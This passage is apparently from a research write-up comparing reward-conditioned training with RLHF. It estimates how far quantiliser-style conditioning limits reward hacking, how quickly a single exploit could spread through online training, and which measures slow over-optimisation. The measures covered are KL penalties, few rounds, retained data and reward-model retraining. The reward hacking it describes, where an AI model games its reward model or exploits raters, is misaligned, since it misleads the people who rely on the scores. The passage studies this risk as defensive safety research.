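$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[c].$$

An ideal model conditioned on the top fifth of responses is a quantiliser with $q = 0.2$, so a harmful behaviour that appears in 0.1% of the data can appear in at most 0.5% of the model's responses. This bound holds even if nobody has identified the harm. PPO with a weak penalty has no comparable bound.

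This helps only if the base distribution is fairly safe. Marks has human demonstrations in mind, but Quark started from GPT-2's own samples, some of which were toxic.

This protection weakens quickly with repetition. Five exact rounds on fresh data, each keeping the best fifth, can make a response 3,125 times as likely, so a habit that started in 0.1% of responses could end up in all of them. A very demanding request can cause the same problem in a single round. Steiner concedes that conditioning also exploits raters, and does so more as the requested score becomes more extreme. He thinks the danger comes from the highest-scoring policies, whichever method finds them. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, however, suggests that extreme requests could be a benefit of training with numerical rewards, since users could ask for a reward of 2 when the highest in the data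 was 1.

### How fast would an exploit spread?

Marks expects online training to lose some of the safety of offline conditioning. An agent trained online for long enough could come to treat reward hacking as normal and highly rewarded. But he thinks the change would be gradual, which would give people time to notice it and rate it lower.

One reply to his post disputes this. A capable model learns how its environment works, so a single lucky discovery might change its whole strategy. If rewards have always been around 100 and one episode earns 10,000, the model's idea of a high reward changes immediately.

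Marks answers that the model learns to imitate past episodes with the requested reward, not to search for ways to obtain it. Suppose training stores 10,000 episodes and always requests a reward in the top 5%. After one exploit occurs, the top 5% contains that episode and 499 normal ones, so a model that always used the exploit would predict the other 499 very badly.

For an ideal learner, Marks is right at first but not for long. The exploit makes up 0.2% of the top group, so it would appear in about 20 of the next 10,000 episodes. If those episodes replaced the old ones, the exploit would make up 4% of the new top group and appear in 400 of the following 10,000 episodes, then in 8,000 of the 10,000 after that. People would have two rounds to find it among thousands of normal episodes before it became common. It could spread faster or slower in a real network, depending on how the network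 generalises.

FCP's responses got shorter over many steps, which is consistent with gradual change. However, the published curves are ten-step moving averages, which would smooth out a sudden jump. Marks proposed more direct tests, such as training an online agent in a small simulated world with a known exploit and measuring how quickly the agent adopts the exploit.

Another objection is that, in tasks with many steps, actions that are each fairly normal can add up to a very abnormal plan. An agent that picks from the best fifth of actions at each of ten steps could be almost ten million times more likely than the original policy to follow a particular plan. In single-turn text, labeling the whole response avoids this because the ceiling then applies to the response as a unit.

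### Is the protection specific to conditioning?

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes measuring how well the scorer's ratings match real judgments on held-out examples, then selecting only as strongly as the scorer's reliability allows. A better scorer would permit a smaller $q$.

Commenters raised two main objections. First, a KL penalty in ordinary RL also limits how far a policy can go to exploit errors in its reward, so conditioning isn't better just because it has a limit. The choice depends on which kind of limit best fits the errors we expect. Marks's own post supports this point. He shows that one version of conditioning, which samples rewards with a bias towards high values in proportion to $\exp(R)$, gives the same policy as RL with a KL penalty. He is more nervous about that version than about a percentile target.

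Second, a limit reduces the damage but doesn't remove it, and developers will always be tempted to optimise a little more. Each small step looks harmless, so they may notice the problem only after they have gone too far. Gillen agrees that some exploitation would remain, but hopes that a limit with a theoretical basis would be harder to dismiss than one set by hand.

The claim about variety has weaker support. A reply to Steiner's post mentions that the output of text-davinci-002 also lacked variety. Many people had blamed RLHF, but OpenAI had trained the model to imitate highly rated samples. Quark likewise lost almost half of its diversity when it trained on the best quantile alone. Maximum-likelihood training therefore doesn't guarantee variety, at least when the data includes only the best responses.

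### What limits the pressure in practice

In the invented example, a **KL penalty** at the strength Quark used helps only a little. If we treat each answer as one token, Quark's coefficient of 0.05 makes empty answers level off at 92% instead of approaching 100%. A coefficient of 1 would hold them to 18%, but two-thirds of the answers would still be ordinary, and fewer would be useful than at the start. The penalty can slow the damage, but in this example it can't replace stopping at the right time.

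The simplest protection is to run **few rounds**. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that RLHF can't run for long before the model learns to game its reward model. Stopping early doesn't always sacrifice much performance. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) found that online preference training in several languages did not improve on the offline version. To choose when to stop, researchers need a measure that wasn't used in training, such as human ratings of a small sample after each round.

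**Retained data** slows selection because old responses take up places in the ranking. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the original responses contains an exploit that outscores everything else. With exact training on fresh data, responses with the exploit would fill the top fifth after five rounds. With Quark's growing pool, this would take ten rounds.

Marks suggests a stricter rule, under which half of the training data always comes from the original human examples. This does surprisingly little if the model also conditions on a percentile. Let the top label stand for the best $1/a_n$ of the original data after $n$ exact rounds. If each round conditions on the best $1/K$ of the mixture, then

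$$a_{n+1} = \frac{K(1+a_n)}{2}, \qquad a_0 = 1.$$

With a top-5% target, $K$ is 20, and three rounds reach the best 1 in 2,110, compared with 1 in 8,000 without the rule. Few of the original examples score high enough to get the top label, so they hardly affect what the model learns for that label. To limit how far the model shifts, researchers would have to keep the reward threshold fixed or keep original examples under the top label.

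**Retraining the reward model** addresses the error itself. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the best method trained each new reward model on the preference data from all the rounds so far. Averaging several reward models took less compute but was generally less effective, although the gap narrowed with larger reward models. Restarting the policy from the original supervised model in every round also helped. Policies that continued from the previous round couldn't recover from early over-optimisation, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

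A conditional loop that keeps all its responses could make such a restart fairly easy. After correcting the scorer, researchers could rescore every stored response and train the original model on the new labels. The old exploits would then become examples of low-scoring text, and the good responses from early rounds would still be available. FCP keeps only its latest answers, so it would have to collect new ones.
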